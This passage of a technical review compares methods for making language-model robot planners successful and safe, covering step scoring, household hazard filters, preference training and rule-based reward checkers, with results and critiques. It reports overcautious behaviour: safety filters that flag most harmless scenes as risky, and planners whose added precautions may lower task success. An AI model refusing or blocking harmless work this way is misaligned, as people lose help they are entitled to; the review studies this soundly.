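Taking the logarithm doesn't change which candidate ranks highest, and it lets the planner add up scores over several steps. In one example from the paper, a robot can pick up a red key or a green ball, and both are equally feasible. Suppose the language model gives 0.5 to the key and 0.4 to the ball, Can gives 0.9 to both, and Pay gives 0.2 to the key and 0.8 to the ball. The key scores higher without Pay, 0.45 to 0.36, but including Pay puts the ball ahead, 0.29 to 0.09.

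Can and Pay are small language models based on BERT (2018). Each takes the goal, the steps so far and the candidate step as text input. Hazra and colleagues trained them on 400 to 800 plans from an expert planning program for each type of task.

Each training example for Can contained the expert's next step and wrong steps taken from elsewhere in the same plan or from a plan for another task. Can learned to give the expert's step the largest share of the total score. This training counts a later step from the same plan as wrong even though it may already be feasible, so Can learns something closer to what the expert would do next than to pure feasibility.

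Pay learns to predict a number that shrinks with distance from the end of the plan. The last step of an expert plan has a target of 1, the step before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1. In an example where δ is 0.6, the target is 1 for declaring the task done, 0.6 for picking up the correct box just before that, and 0 for picking up a box of the wrong colour. Pay tends to score "done" highly even when the task is unfinished, but Can gives it a low score until its preconditions hold.

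The planner can use the combined score in a greedy search, which takes the best next step each time and never revises earlier choices, or in a beam search, which keeps several partial plans. With the settings in *SayCanPay*, beam search usually extends each of three partial plans with six candidate steps, then keeps the best three of the eighteen. When all three are complete, it chooses the one with the highest average score per step. The planner finishes the whole plan before anything moves, so these scores are plan-level rewards.

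The tests covered four kinds of task. Two came from Ravens, a simulated tabletop, where the robot moved disks in a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or put coloured blocks into bowls. In BabyAI, a grid world, it fetched objects and often had to unlock doors on the way. VirtualHome simulates household activities such as reading a book. The table gives results for beam search with Vicuna, an open language model with 13 billion parameters. The first three columns of numbers show how many plans out of 100 reached the goal. The last three show how many out of another 100 reached it in as few steps as the expert plan.

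| Task | Goal reached: Say | Say and Can | All three | Expert length: Say | Say and Can | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 54 | 68 | 70 | 20 | 47 | 52 |
| Blocks in bowls | 52 | 52 | 56 | 38 | 42 | 56 |
| BabyAI | 72 | 94 | 94 | 56 | 56 | 62 |
| VirtualHome | 48 | 52 | 53 | 20 | 26 | 30 |

Pay worked roughly as its designers intended. Per hundred plans, it added at most 4 successful ones but 4 to 14 of expert length. The smaller differences could be due to chance. With Flan-T5, the other language model tested, Pay lowered the number of successful BabyAI plans from 36 to 30 but raised the number of expert length from 30 to 34.

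Both language models are far weaker than current ones, and a modern planner would probably need less help with a simple puzzle. The experiment is still useful because it measures efficiency separately from success, which few studies of plan scoring do. Computing the extra scores took almost no time. Planning took about 17 seconds with greedy search and 35 with beam search, nearly all of it spent running the language model.

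### Feasibility depends on earlier steps

Whether a robot can carry out a step often depends on how it carried out the one before. Suppose it has to put the peach on a low shelf. Grasping the peach from above works 95 per cent of the time, but the arm then usually hits the shelf above, so placing works only 10 per cent of the time. Grasping from the side works 80 per cent of the time, and placing then works 90 per cent of the time. A score for the grasp alone is higher for the grip from above, but the grip from the side completes both steps 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for the grip from above.

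Text2Motion, a planning system from 2023, was built for tasks like this. In its greedy search, the score of a candidate skill is

usefulness × feasibility

Usefulness is the probability the language model assigns to the skill's description, given the instruction and the steps so far. Feasibility is the estimated probability that the robot can execute the skill with particular settings, such as where to grip. The system estimates feasibility for a later step by first predicting the state that the earlier steps will produce. It can then adjust an earlier grip to make a later placement possible.

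Text2Motion also has a faster method, in which the language model writes a whole plan and the system multiplies the feasibility estimates for all its steps. This assumes that a skill's success depends only on its settings and starting state. Agia (2026), who helped develop the system, reports in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that tasks with such geometric dependencies require feasibility planning, and that a hybrid of the two methods combines their strengths. The feasibility estimates rely on accurate predictions of each state, and errors in these predictions can grow with each step.

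### Preferences about how the robot does the task

A feasible plan may still be unpleasant for the person working with the robot. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) builds on Text2Motion to account for this. In their example, a person being handed a screwdriver wants to take it by the handle, so the robot should hold it by the metal rod.

The system handles preferences at three levels. At the task level, GPT-4 writes the sequence of skills. At the motion level, it writes short Python functions that score from 0 to 1 how well an action fits the request, such as whether the robot grips the rod. At the control level, it chooses settings such as how fast the robot may move near a person. The controller guarantees safety independently of the preference scores by calculating where the robot and the person could move next and limiting the robot accordingly.

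Motion preferences can depend on the rest of the plan. If the robot has to put the screwdriver down and pick it up again to turn it round, the person has no reason to care about the first grip. The language model therefore takes the whole sequence of skills as input when it writes the functions.

Thumm and colleagues multiply preference and feasibility at every step. They argue that adding the two, as many earlier methods do, can make a robot choose a plan that fails. Their illustration compares three ways of handing over the screwdriver, each with a pick and a handover:

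| Plan | Feasibility of the two steps | Preference for the two steps | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, but ignores the preference | 1.0, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Preferred, but the pick is impossible | 0, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Meets both requirements in part | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.08 |

Adding the scores selects the impossible plan because its high preference score makes up for its feasibility of zero. A designer could give feasibility more weight, but in this example only a weight between 1.5 and 1.6 selects the third plan. Below that range the impossible plan is still selected, and above it the plan that ignores the person is selected. Multiplying the scores selects the third plan without this tuning, but that plan has only an estimated 12 per cent chance of success, so a robot would need a minimum score below which it asks for help or plans again.

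Thumm and colleagues tested the two formulas on ten simulated object-rearrangement tasks. Multiplying the scores led to success about as often as adding them or ignoring preferences, or more often, and gave clearly higher preference scores. The functions did worse on vague requests, such as placing something as far to the left as possible.

In a separate user study, 18 people, 16 of whom had experience with robotics, worked with a real robot arm on the screwdriver task. Text2Motion had no way to use a preference for taking the handle, and 94 per cent of participants liked it less than the version that followed this preference. When participants gave their own instructions, 67 per cent preferred the result to the preset version. This is good evidence that people notice and value a preferred motion. It is weaker evidence that multiplying the scores is better than adding them, because no participant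 tried a robot that added them. GPT-4 took about 29 seconds per request, which is acceptable when a person sets up a task but too slow for a preference that changes during a handover.

### Predicting collisions before a skill runs

Li and colleagues replaced hand-written safety rules with a learned prediction. In their Safe Planner, a network uses the scene and pictures of an object from five sides to estimate how many collisions the robot would cause by using each skill on that object. They trained the network on simulated runs, counting collisions between the robot and other objects and among the objects themselves.

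The planner was GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023. It had trouble interpreting the raw numbers, so the system turned them into a ranking in words, starting with "The safest operator is to pick the bowl." The planner used the ranking and the task to choose the next skill, but it did not have to pick the top-ranked one. The system made a new ranking after each skill.

In simulated household tasks, the safety module reduced average collisions by 20 to 46 per cent across six settings, with 100 runs in each. In the most crowded setting, the average fell from 10.59 collisions per run to 6.21. Success rates changed little, ranging from a gain of 3 percentage points in one setting to a loss of 7 in another. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to longer plans, since a robot that first moves obstacles out of the way has more steps that can go wrong.

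On a real arm, the same module, with no further training, reduced a collision score from 2.0 to 0.2 on a table with three objects and from 4.2 to 1.0 with five. The score added one point for each unrelated object that moved and two for each that fell over. With seven objects piled closely together, the planner never succeeded without the module and succeeded in 70 per cent of runs with it, because the arm had to clear a path to reach the target. These averages come from only ten runs each, but they show that safety and usefulness don't always conflict, since removing an obstacle that blocks the task helps with both.

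Turning the predicted collision counts into a ranking discards information about how dangerous each action is. The top-ranked action might cause no collisions or five, and the ranking alone would not show which. The module also predicts only collisions, so it would not rank the peach's dirty plate below a clean one.

### Filters for household hazards

Two systems from 2026 cover a wider range of hazards. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that takes an image and a proposed action and returns whether the action is risky, which of seven types of risk it involves, and what causes the risk. The types include fire, electricity, falls and contamination. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip is not. The training set contains 15,100 pairs, each combining a synthetic image with an action. About half of the pairs are harmless,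 so that the filter learns to judge the action together with the scene.

*HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks an instruction against an image of the scene. Its filter first draws boxes around the objects the robot will handle and any others that could make the task dangerous, then decides whether the task is safe. The training images are real indoor photographs edited by an image model, often in pairs. One image in a pair might show a metal bowl in a microwave and the other a ceramic bowl, both with the instruction to heat the food. The filter was trained on worked examples and then with GRPO, using rewards for a correct verdict, a correct explanation and accurately placed boxes.

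For both filters, false alarms matter as much as missed hazards, since they can stop a robot from doing anything useful. General-purpose models raise many false alarms. Choi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model from 2025, classified 83.3 per cent of harmless scenes as risky. When it checked the steps of safe plans in IS-Bench, it flagged 88 per cent of the risky steps, but only about 22 per cent of its alarms were correct.

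HomeGuard did much better on its own benchmark of 784 images. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, found 91 per cent of unsafe scenes and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of safe ones. Gemini 3 Pro found 87 per cent and raised false alarms on 25 per cent. A detection rate means little by itself, however. When an experiment removed the rewards for placing boxes, the smaller HomeGuard model still found 91 per cent of the hazards, but its false alarms rose from 22 to 42 per cent.

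If a filter with a 13 per cent false-alarm rate checked six harmless steps per plan and its mistakes were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 57 per cent of plans. Performance also changed on two outside benchmarks that include safe scenes, where the larger HomeGuard model raised false alarms on 25 and 31 per cent of those scenes. On the first benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro was better than HomeGuard at both finding risks and avoiding false alarms.

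EMBGuard did poorly on real photographs. Its two versions, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gave the right verdict on 52 and 54 per cent of 329 test cases, compared with 58 per cent for the best commercial model tested. On a smaller sample that people also judged, both versions scored 50.5 per cent, about chance level, while people scored 85.6 per cent. On synthetic images like those in its training set, EMBGuard reached 68 and 71 per cent. Choi and colleagues correctly describe this as competitive with much larger models, but none of the models would be reliable as the final safety check in a real kitchen.

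A correct warning helps most when it also identifies the right hazard. Choi and colleagues gave planners different filters' outputs at risky steps and compared the planners' next action with one that people had chosen. The actions matched 90 per cent of the time when the warning gave the correct type and cause of the risk, and 28 per cent of the time when both were wrong. On the real photographs, however, EMBGuard identified the cause correctly in at most 15 per cent of the risky cases it detected.

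Lu, Zhou and colleagues gave HomeGuard's warnings to a planner, the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on tasks from IS-Bench. Task completion rose from 61 to 74 per cent, and safe completion rose from 30 to 46 per cent. This is a better result than that of the prompt that made models list the risks first, which raised safety but lowered success. However, the planner completed more than a third of its finished tasks unsafely.

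The EMBGuard filter takes 0.5 to 0.7 seconds per judgement on a single graphics processor, so checking a six-step plan adds about 3 to 4 seconds. HomeGuard takes nearly 10 seconds per judgement, or about a minute if it checks every step of the same plan. A household robot could wait that long before starting a task, but not when it has to react to a falling object. Both filters judge still images, so neither can detect a lit stove outside the camera's view. Neither team has tested its filter on a physical robot.

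### When nobody proposes the right step

Scoring can only select from the steps that the language model proposes. To measure how much this matters, Hazra and colleagues replaced the language model with a program that always offered the correct step along with two wrong ones. With greedy search and all three scores, success on the Tower of Hanoi task rose from 50 to 92 per cent, so most of the failures had come from poor proposals. On VirtualHome it rose only from 52 to 64 per cent, because the scoring often favoured a wrong step even when the correct one was available.

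More varied proposals can give the scorer better candidates to choose from. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a vision-language model rephrase the instruction in several ways before the robot starts. A vision-language-action model then proposes several short motions for each phrasing, and a learned scorer called CoVer picks the best combination of phrasing and motion. In a test on recorded robot data, rephrasing produced candidates closer to the expert's motion than repeated sampling from a single phrasing did, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

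That test assumed a perfect scorer that already knew the expert's motion, so it shows the most that selection could improve results, and a real scorer will achieve less. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit. Choosing among 10,000 candidates with a perfect scorer reduced the error of OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, by 59 per cent. When the scorer had more than 100 purely random motions to choose from, its choice beat OpenVLA's single best guess.

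### Gains from search and losses from a bad scorer

A system with a scorer may outperform one without it partly because it searches more widely. In *SayCanPay*, Vicuna completed none of the 100 VirtualHome tasks when it always chose the most likely next token, 32 when it compared whole candidate steps, and 48 with beam search, all using only its own probabilities. Adding the Can and Pay scorers raised this to 53, so most of the improvement came from the wider search. Measuring a scorer's contribution requires comparing it with another way of choosing from the same candidates, such as the planner's own probabilities or a random pick.

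Learned scores can also make a good planner worse. When Hazra and colleagues changed the blocks-in-bowls task to include unseen colours and more blocks, Flan-T5 with greedy search still completed 94 tasks out of 100 using its own probabilities. Adding the Can score reduced this to 26, and adding Pay reduced it further to 18. The scorers had learned from a narrow set of expert plans, and their errors outweighed the language model's mostly correct choices. A scorer that has learned nothing may do less damage. When Li and colleagues used a version of their safety network that had failed to train, there were about as many collisions as with no network, though the planner in that system could ignore the ranking.

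Scorers for motions have also had mixed results. RoboMonkey trained its scorer on 20 million pairs of motions sampled from a reference robot model, with the motion closer to a human expert's marked as the better one in each pair. The scorer raised OpenVLA's average success rate by 9 percentage points, to 47.5 per cent, on four simulated tasks and by 25 points on unfamiliar real-world tasks. V-GPS, an earlier scorer, lowered OpenVLA's success rate in the same simulated tests.

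According to *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), RoboMonkey compares only small variations of one motion, not different strategies. Because its scorer learned from motions typical of a robot model, it also reinforces that model's existing tendencies. Such a scorer may suit another model less well, so engineers who reuse one should first check that it selects better motions than the new model does on its own.

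CoVer avoids one part of this problem by training on recorded demonstrations rather than samples from a particular robot model. The scorer learns to match each scene and instruction with the correct motion, treating the other motions in the training batch as wrong answers. In simulated tests, training the scorer worked better than training the robot model further on the same data, with gains of 22 per cent on familiar tasks and 13 per cent on unfamiliar ones. However, the robot has to run the scorer whenever it acts, which training the planner on preferences can make unnecessary.

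## Experiments that train the planner on preferences

For each preference pair, a person or a program decides before training which of two steps or plans is better. If that decision is wrong, training teaches the planner to prefer the worse one.

### Where the pairs come from

People can compare the options themselves. In CHOP, a 2026 robot navigation method that Lee and colleagues cite, people choose among alternative paths drawn for a single camera image. A household plan takes longer to judge than a path, and people did not choose between plans in any of the four experiments below.

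Language models are cheaper judges. *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner* (Wang, Fei and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rate each step that a planner proposed. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead gave a language model a safe plan and asked it to write an unsafe version.

Preference pairs can also come from the planner's own runs in a simulator. Jiao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TCPO*, compared steps mainly by whether the run succeeded, and Lee and colleagues used runs that broke a safety rule. These pairs contain mistakes the planner actually makes, whereas a language model asked to spoil a plan may invent mistakes the planner would never make.

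### How SafeBranch builds a pair

Lee and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, and ran it on IS-Bench tasks. A program checked the benchmark's safety rules before each action and again when the task was complete. The program found 853 violations in 608 runs, 268 of them before an action and 585 at the end.

In one run, the robot has to clean an electric fan. It turns on the tap, soaks a paper towel and proposes to wipe the fan, which is still running. The program detects the rule violation before the robot moves. GPT-4o, acting as a critic, then takes the image, the history and the broken rule, and writes a hint to turn the fan off first. The simulator returns to the moment before the wipe, and the planner, now with the hint in its prompt, chooses to turn the fan off. The system then deletes the hint, so that both actions, wiping the fan and turning it off,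 follow the same images, instruction and history.

The robot goes on to wipe the fan and signals DONE with the tap still running. For a hazard found at the end, the critic also has to work out which step to change. Here the planner only has to add a final action that turns off the tap. If the robot had put something in a dangerous place, the simulator would have gone back to the step where it did so.

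A language model filtered the candidate pairs down to 675, and the researchers reviewed these and kept 633. They trained on the 475 from training tasks and set aside the 158 from test tasks. In a sample of 100 pairs, the filter agreed with human reviewers 93 per cent of the time. The critic did worse on hazards that depended on earlier events. The new action avoided the hazard in 255 of the 390 candidates of this kind.

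The planner first imitates the safe actions briefly, then trains on the pairs with the standard DPO loss, so the new part of SafeBranch is its data. Deleting the hints from the training prompts was essential. When the researchers left them in and tested without them, the share of tasks completed safely fell from 0.281 to 0.138. For a planner trained only by imitation, it fell from 0.219 to zero. One planner trained with the hints justified an action by citing "step guidance" that was no longer in its prompt.

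### Results on IS-Bench

Of the 161 IS-Bench tasks, 110 define safety risks. Lee and colleagues used 78 of these for training and 32 for testing. They also made two larger test sets by changing the tasks. In one, each scene contains an extra object, such as a vase or a knife. In the other, the instruction names a target object that is not a target in any original task.

| Training | Task success, 32 tasks | Safe success, 32 tasks | Safe success, extra object (147 tasks) | Safe success, new target (138 tasks) |
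|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Imitation of safe actions | 0.594 | 0.219 | 0.347 | 0.434 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 0.656 | 0.000 | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Branch pairs | 0.594 | 0.281 | 0.355 | 0.469 |

On the original test tasks, safe success rose from one task in 32 to nine. If training had no effect, a gap that large would appear only about once in 80 comparisons, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for nine successes in 32 tasks runs from 16 to 45 per cent.

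The sample is too small to rank branch pairs above imitation. Imitation produced seven safe successes, two fewer than with branch pairs, and chance alone would often create a gap that size. The fall in plain task success from 21 tasks to 19 is equally uncertain. Lee and colleagues also trained each planner only once, and they used the same 32 tasks to choose which saved version of each planner to report, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high. The planner trained on branch pairs scored 0.281 after 30 training steps, 0.161 after 50 and 0.034 after 150, by which point its task success had halved to 0.310.

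The evidence against whole-trajectory preferences is stronger. On both larger test sets, branch pairs led to at least three times as many safe successes as trajectory pairs. The trajectory pairs may have taught the planner to succeed rather than to be safe, since some of the rejected runs had failed at the task. To check this, the researchers built a version in which both runs of every pair completed the task. It did no better, with safe success of 0.000, 0.097 and 0.063 on the three test sets. The branch pairs' shared history is therefore the most likely reason for the difference, as the theory of credit assignment would suggest.

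Imitation came closer to matching branch pairs, with safe success only 0.008 and 0.035 lower on the larger sets. Branch pairs had a clearer advantage in the share of individual safety conditions that the planner met, with 0.589 against 0.390 when there was an extra object and 0.795 against 0.689 when the target was new. Safe success requires meeting every condition, so meeting more of them doesn't always raise that score.

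Both alternatives failed the peach task. The planner trained by imitation prepared the plate properly but then kept placing the peach, while the planner trained on whole trajectories put the peach on the dirty plate and stopped. These are single runs, but they match the weaknesses that theory predicts for the two methods.

The gain from 0.048 to 0.469 on new target objects is the largest in the experiment, and the paper's introduction describes it as a result on unseen objects. However, these test sets may be more familiar to the planner than that description suggests. The researchers made at most two extra-object versions of each task, so the 147 versions came from at least 74 tasks. Only 32 tasks were held out for testing, so most of those 74 or more were not, and many were probably training tasks. The changed tasks also seem easier in general, because the untrained planner completed 80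 to 90 per cent of them, compared with 66 per cent of the originals.

### A second benchmark and a critic that stays

Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on SafetyALFRED, a benchmark of recorded household tasks with different actions and hazards. Because there was no simulator to rewind, they asked the planner for the next action at each recorded hazard, once with the type of hazard as a hint and once without. They kept a pair of answers if the hinted one matched the benchmark's safe action, which left 367 pairs.

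Accuracy at hazards rose from 0.274 to 0.438. It rose from 0.034 to 0.428 for property damage and from 0.048 to 0.202 for misuse of appliances, but stayed at 0.079 for food spoilage, where the method had produced no training pairs. The result suggests that the procedure can work on another benchmark. However, the planner had trained on new pairs from that benchmark, so the experiment didn't test whether safe behavior learned on IS-Bench carries over. The comparison also did not include imitation. Accuracy here means matching one recorded action, so it doesn't show whether the planner could finish a task safely.

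Training did not match the results of using a strong critic during the task. With GPT-4o checking its steps, the untrained planner reached safe success of 0.406 on the original test tasks, 0.524 with an extra object and 0.616 with a new target, all higher than the scores for branch pairs. This critic relied on the simulator's rule checks, which would not be available in a real kitchen. The planner also did not always follow the critic's advice. In 34 of 46 unsafe runs with an extra object, the critic identified the missing clean-up step, but the planner left it out again. Using the planner's own model as the critic helped little, with safe success of 0.071 on the original tasks.

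The main argument for training the planner is that it eventually takes less computation than using a critic to check every step. Building the preference pairs took 1,875 calls to GPT-4o, and collecting the data and training took about 67 hours of GPU time. A critic would make the same number of calls in about 235 tasks, and a household robot in regular use would soon do more than that.

### Preferences about actions and their results

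D2PO, the method of Wang and colleagues, aims to make a planner more successful and efficient by teaching it what its actions do. During data collection, a small planner suggests five next steps at each point in a simulated task. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 5 how much each step contributes to the goal. The simulator scores the step 5 if the robot can carry it out and 0 if it cannot. The search continues from any step whose two scores average at least 3.75, so an executable step needs at least 2.5 from GPT-4o.

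Once the search reaches the goal, the steps on the successful path become the preferred steps, and the others suggested at the same points become the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues describe D2PO as using trajectory-level preferences, but the two steps in each pair follow the same history, as in branch pairs. The label has a different meaning here, because a rejected step might have led to the goal by another route and so need not be a mistake.

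D2PO also builds pairs of predictions. In one example, the robot is holding an apple and opens a microwave. The preferred prediction describes an open microwave with a plate inside, and the rejected one describes a fridge, which is what the robot would have seen after a different action. The total loss is

loss for actions + λ · loss for predictions

where both parts are DPO losses and λ is 1. The planner doesn't have to write predictions when it works. Learning to make them is meant to improve its choice of actions.

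Wang and colleagues trained three models on 4,500 examples for imitation and 15,000 preference pairs. They tested the models on 549 tasks in rooms with familiar layouts and 646 in rooms with new layouts. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | Familiar: imitation | Action pairs | Both kinds | New: imitation | Action pairs | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 44.6 | 53.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 61.5 |
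| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41.4 | 49.5 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 43.0 | 46.1 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 52.3 | 57.6 |

Adding the predictions improved success by 3 to 5 percentage points in all six comparisons. These comparisons are better evidence for preference training than the 32 tasks of SafeBranch, although they measure success, not safety. GPT-4o, which had rated the steps, completed only 14 per cent of the familiar tasks without examples. A model can therefore be a useful judge of single steps without being a good planner, at least when a simulator confirms which paths reach the goal.

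The evidence on efficiency is weaker than it first appears. Wang and colleagues multiply each success by the length of the expert's plan divided by the length of the planner's, with a maximum of 1, so a successful plan twice as long as the expert's earns half the credit. For Qwen2-VL-7B in familiar rooms, this score rose from 40.3 after imitation to 53.3 after D2PO. Most of that increase came from completing more tasks. The average credit per successful plan, which is the score divided by the success rate, rose only from 90 to 92 per cent. It rose more for Llama-3.2-11B, from 82 to 88 per cent.

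### Preferences about the reasoning before an action

Many planners write a short explanation before they name an action. Jiao and colleagues argue that training should focus on this reasoning, because training on actions can break the connection between the reasoning and the action. A planner may reason sensibly and then output an action the robot cannot perform.

Their method, TCPO, applies a DPO-style loss to the reasoning at each step. It weights each side of the comparison by the probability that the reasoning leads to the chosen action, so reasoning followed by an almost random action counts for less. A further penalty keeps the path from reasoning to action close to that of the original model. The preference label comes from a simple score:

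50 × success rate − 1 if the action is not allowed

Jiao and colleagues discount the score over time, so steps closer to success can earn more. In their formula, both options in a pair follow the same history, but in the experiments they describe grouping the collected data by task type. This matches the options less closely than restoring the simulator to a particular moment would.

The planner, a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters, was first trained to imitate 45,000 examples written by GPT-4. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, TCPO completed 26.7 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 18.8 per cent for standard DPO, 22.1 per cent for D3PO (another preference method) and 20.0 per cent for PPO (a common reinforcement-learning method). Using only the weighting or only the penalty gave about 23 per cent, so both seem to contribute.

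The test behind these numbers seems to have been small, because several results for single task types equal fractions with small denominators, such as 1 in 3, 2 in 7 and 1 in 17. On a separate set of card games, TCPO scored 42.9 per cent, while the PPO baseline scored 42.7 in one comparison and 32.8 in another. Training on reasoning may still be a sound idea, but the experiment doesn't establish how much it helps a household planner.

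### Unsafe versions of safe plans

Huang and colleagues work with plans that a language model writes in full before the robot moves. Their method, Safe-Align, starts from reference plans in an existing household dataset. A language model rewrites each of these safe plans as an unsafe one, a program checks that the robot could carry out the unsafe plan, and people remove poor examples, which left 1,809 pairs. In one pair, for cleaning a bathroom, the safe plan pours the cleaner onto a rag and the unsafe plan pours it onto the floor, where someone could slip.

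The two plans in a pair often begin with the same steps, and Safe-Align gives these less weight. The score of a plan is

(β / number of steps) × (μ × log-probability of the shared steps + log-probability of the rest)

with μ set to 0.75. Training pushes the safe plan's score above the unsafe plan's by a fixed margin. The weight μ does less than one might expect. The shared steps have the same probability in both plans, so they would cancel out completely if the plans were equally long. After the plans diverge, the formula compares everything that follows, which makes the signal less precise than a branch pair but more precise than a comparison of two unrelated runs.

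Huang and colleagues tested three models on 199 examples from VirtualHome, comparing versions trained with Safe-Align to versions trained only by imitation. Each cell in the table gives the imitation result first, then the Safe-Align result. The last column is calculated from the other published rates.

| Model | Safe plans | Successful plans | Safe and successful, out of 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87.9%, 96.5% | 69.9%, 69.4% | 131, 136 |
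| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.5%, 96.0% | 73.4%, 72.9% | 135, 139 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9%, 93.5% | 75.4%, 68.8% | 130, 133 |

Plans clearly became safer, but the number that were both safe and successful rose by only three to five. Much of the safety improvement must therefore have come from plans that still failed at the task or, for Mistral, from the loss of some plans that had succeeded unsafely. Each result comes from a single run.

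A larger test used 2,027 hazardous tasks that language models had helped to write. The share of safe plans from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 78.6 per cent with imitation to 82.0 per cent with DPO and 86.4 per cent with Safe-Align. The test did not measure whether the plans completed the tasks, so a plan that achieved nothing could count as safe.

Ordinary DPO on whole plans improved safety in this experiment but not in SafeBranch, probably partly because of how the preference pairs were made. When a model rewrites a safe plan into an unsafe one, the two plans differ mainly in the hazard, whereas two separate runs differ in many ways unrelated to safety.

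### What the labels leave out

| Method | Why one option is preferred | Does the label include safety? | Does it include efficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBranch | It avoids breaking a benchmark rule | Yes | No |
| D2PO | It lies on a path that reached the goal | No | Only through GPT-4o's rating |
| TCPO | The run succeeded and the action was allowed | No | Only through discounting |
| Safe-Align | It comes from the reference plan, not the unsafe version | Yes | No |

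None of these labels records what the person in the house would have wanted. In SafeBranch, people only checked whether the finished pairs were usable. GPT-4o helped write the hints and filter the pairs, so this review was a useful safeguard against its mistakes, but the review could not add a hazard that the benchmark's rules had missed.

The choice of rules also affects what a safety score means. The three SafeBranch test sets contained 680 safety conditions, 360 of which concerned collisions or tripping, for example over an open cabinet door. The trained planner met 55 per cent of these, but only 8 of the 36 conditions about fire and 1 of the 13 about water damage. The average score counts every condition equally, although most people would probably worry more about a lit stove than an open cabinet.

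In preliminary tests, Huang and colleagues asked people to judge plans using only the definitions of eight kinds of hazard. They scored the trained planners with a program that links actions and the final states of objects to those hazards, because they had found language models unreliable as judges. The program is consistent, but it reflects its designers' idea of a hazard, which other people may not share. Some people, for example, pour cleaner straight onto the floor.

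Efficiency is the largest gap. In a SafeBranch pair, the safe action is often an extra one, such as switching off a fan or closing a door, and the rejected action is always unsafe, so the planner never learns from these pairs that a precaution was unnecessary. Task success fell from 0.899 to 0.819 on tasks with an extra object and from 0.803 to 0.694 on tasks with a new target. These drops are harder to attribute to chance than the loss of two tasks on the original set. Excess caution may be part of the reason, though the experiment did not test this. A simulator already counts steps, so a designer could add pairs in which both plans are safe and successful and the shorter one is preferred.

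## Experiments that train the planner on automatic checks and safety costs

A checker can score any plan the planner writes, including plans with mistakes that first appear during training, whereas a preference pair covers only two options collected before training. When a checker rejects a plan, it can also report which step broke which rule, and an engineer can read the rule to see whether it makes sense. A checker's rules may have gaps, but it doesn't have the blind spots that a learned reward model may pick up from its training data.

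### Writing a planning problem down exactly

A checker needs an exact description of the task, usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain lists the facts that can be true, such as "nut 1 is tight", and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A PDDL problem adds the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A program can then step through a plan, checking each action's preconditions and applying its effects, without simulating any physics.

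In Spanner, a standard test domain, a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts at several connected locations. The worker cannot tighten a nut without holding a spanner, so that is a precondition. But suppose nut 1 secures the foundation and has to be tight before nut 2. A plan that tightens them in the wrong order can meet every precondition and still end with both nuts tight. PDDL3, a later version of the language, can rule this plan out with a trajectory constraint, which applies to the whole sequence of states:

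(sometime-before (tightened nut2) (tightened nut1))

Designers have to choose these constraints carefully. In the peach task, a rule that the plate must be clean at some time before the peach is on it would allow a robot to wipe the plate, soil it again and then put the peach down. A better rule would forbid any state in which the peach is on a dirty plate.

### Problems that rule out the default plan

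Xu and colleagues built SLoSa around a PDDL3 checker. If a planner's usual plan already satisfies a constraint, training on that problem teaches it nothing about obeying the constraint. They therefore had a conventional search program solve each problem first, then added a constraint that the resulting plan broke and searched for another plan. They kept the problem only if the checker confirmed that the first plan solved the original version but broke the new constraint, and that the second plan solved the constrained version.

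The constraints follow four patterns. They require events to happen in a certain order, make the robot pass through a safe intermediate state, forbid the use of a faulty or reserved resource, or make the robot visit a checkpoint. Besides Spanner, the problems come from Blocksworld (restacking blocks), Ferry (transporting cars) and Grippers (carrying objects between rooms).

The planners were three open models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, compressed to run on a robot's own computer. The first stage of training taught them to imitate verified plans for 1,000 prompts. The second stage used GRPO on another 1,000 prompts from different problems, with each model writing four plans per prompt.

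### The reward ladder

The checker runs its tests in a fixed order, and the first failure determines the range of the reward. For example, the shortest solution to a Spanner problem might have five steps: pick up two spanners, walk to the nuts, tighten nut 1 and tighten nut 2.

| First failure | Range of reward | Example | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format error | −1 | The plan names an object that doesn't exist | −1 |
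| Precondition violation | −0.9 to −0.7 | The worker picks up both spanners and tries to tighten nut 1 without walking to it | −0.775 |
| Safety violation | −0.6 to −0.4 | The worker tightens nut 2 before nut 1 | −0.433 |
| Goal failure | −0.3 to −0.1 | The worker tightens nut 1 and stops | −0.133 |
| None | 1 | The worker follows the five-step solution | 1 |

To place a plan within its range, a search program finds the length of the shortest plan from the starting state, d₀, and from the state where the plan failed, d₁. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, progress is

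(d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁)

and the reward is

bottom of the range + width of the range × (progress + 1) / 2

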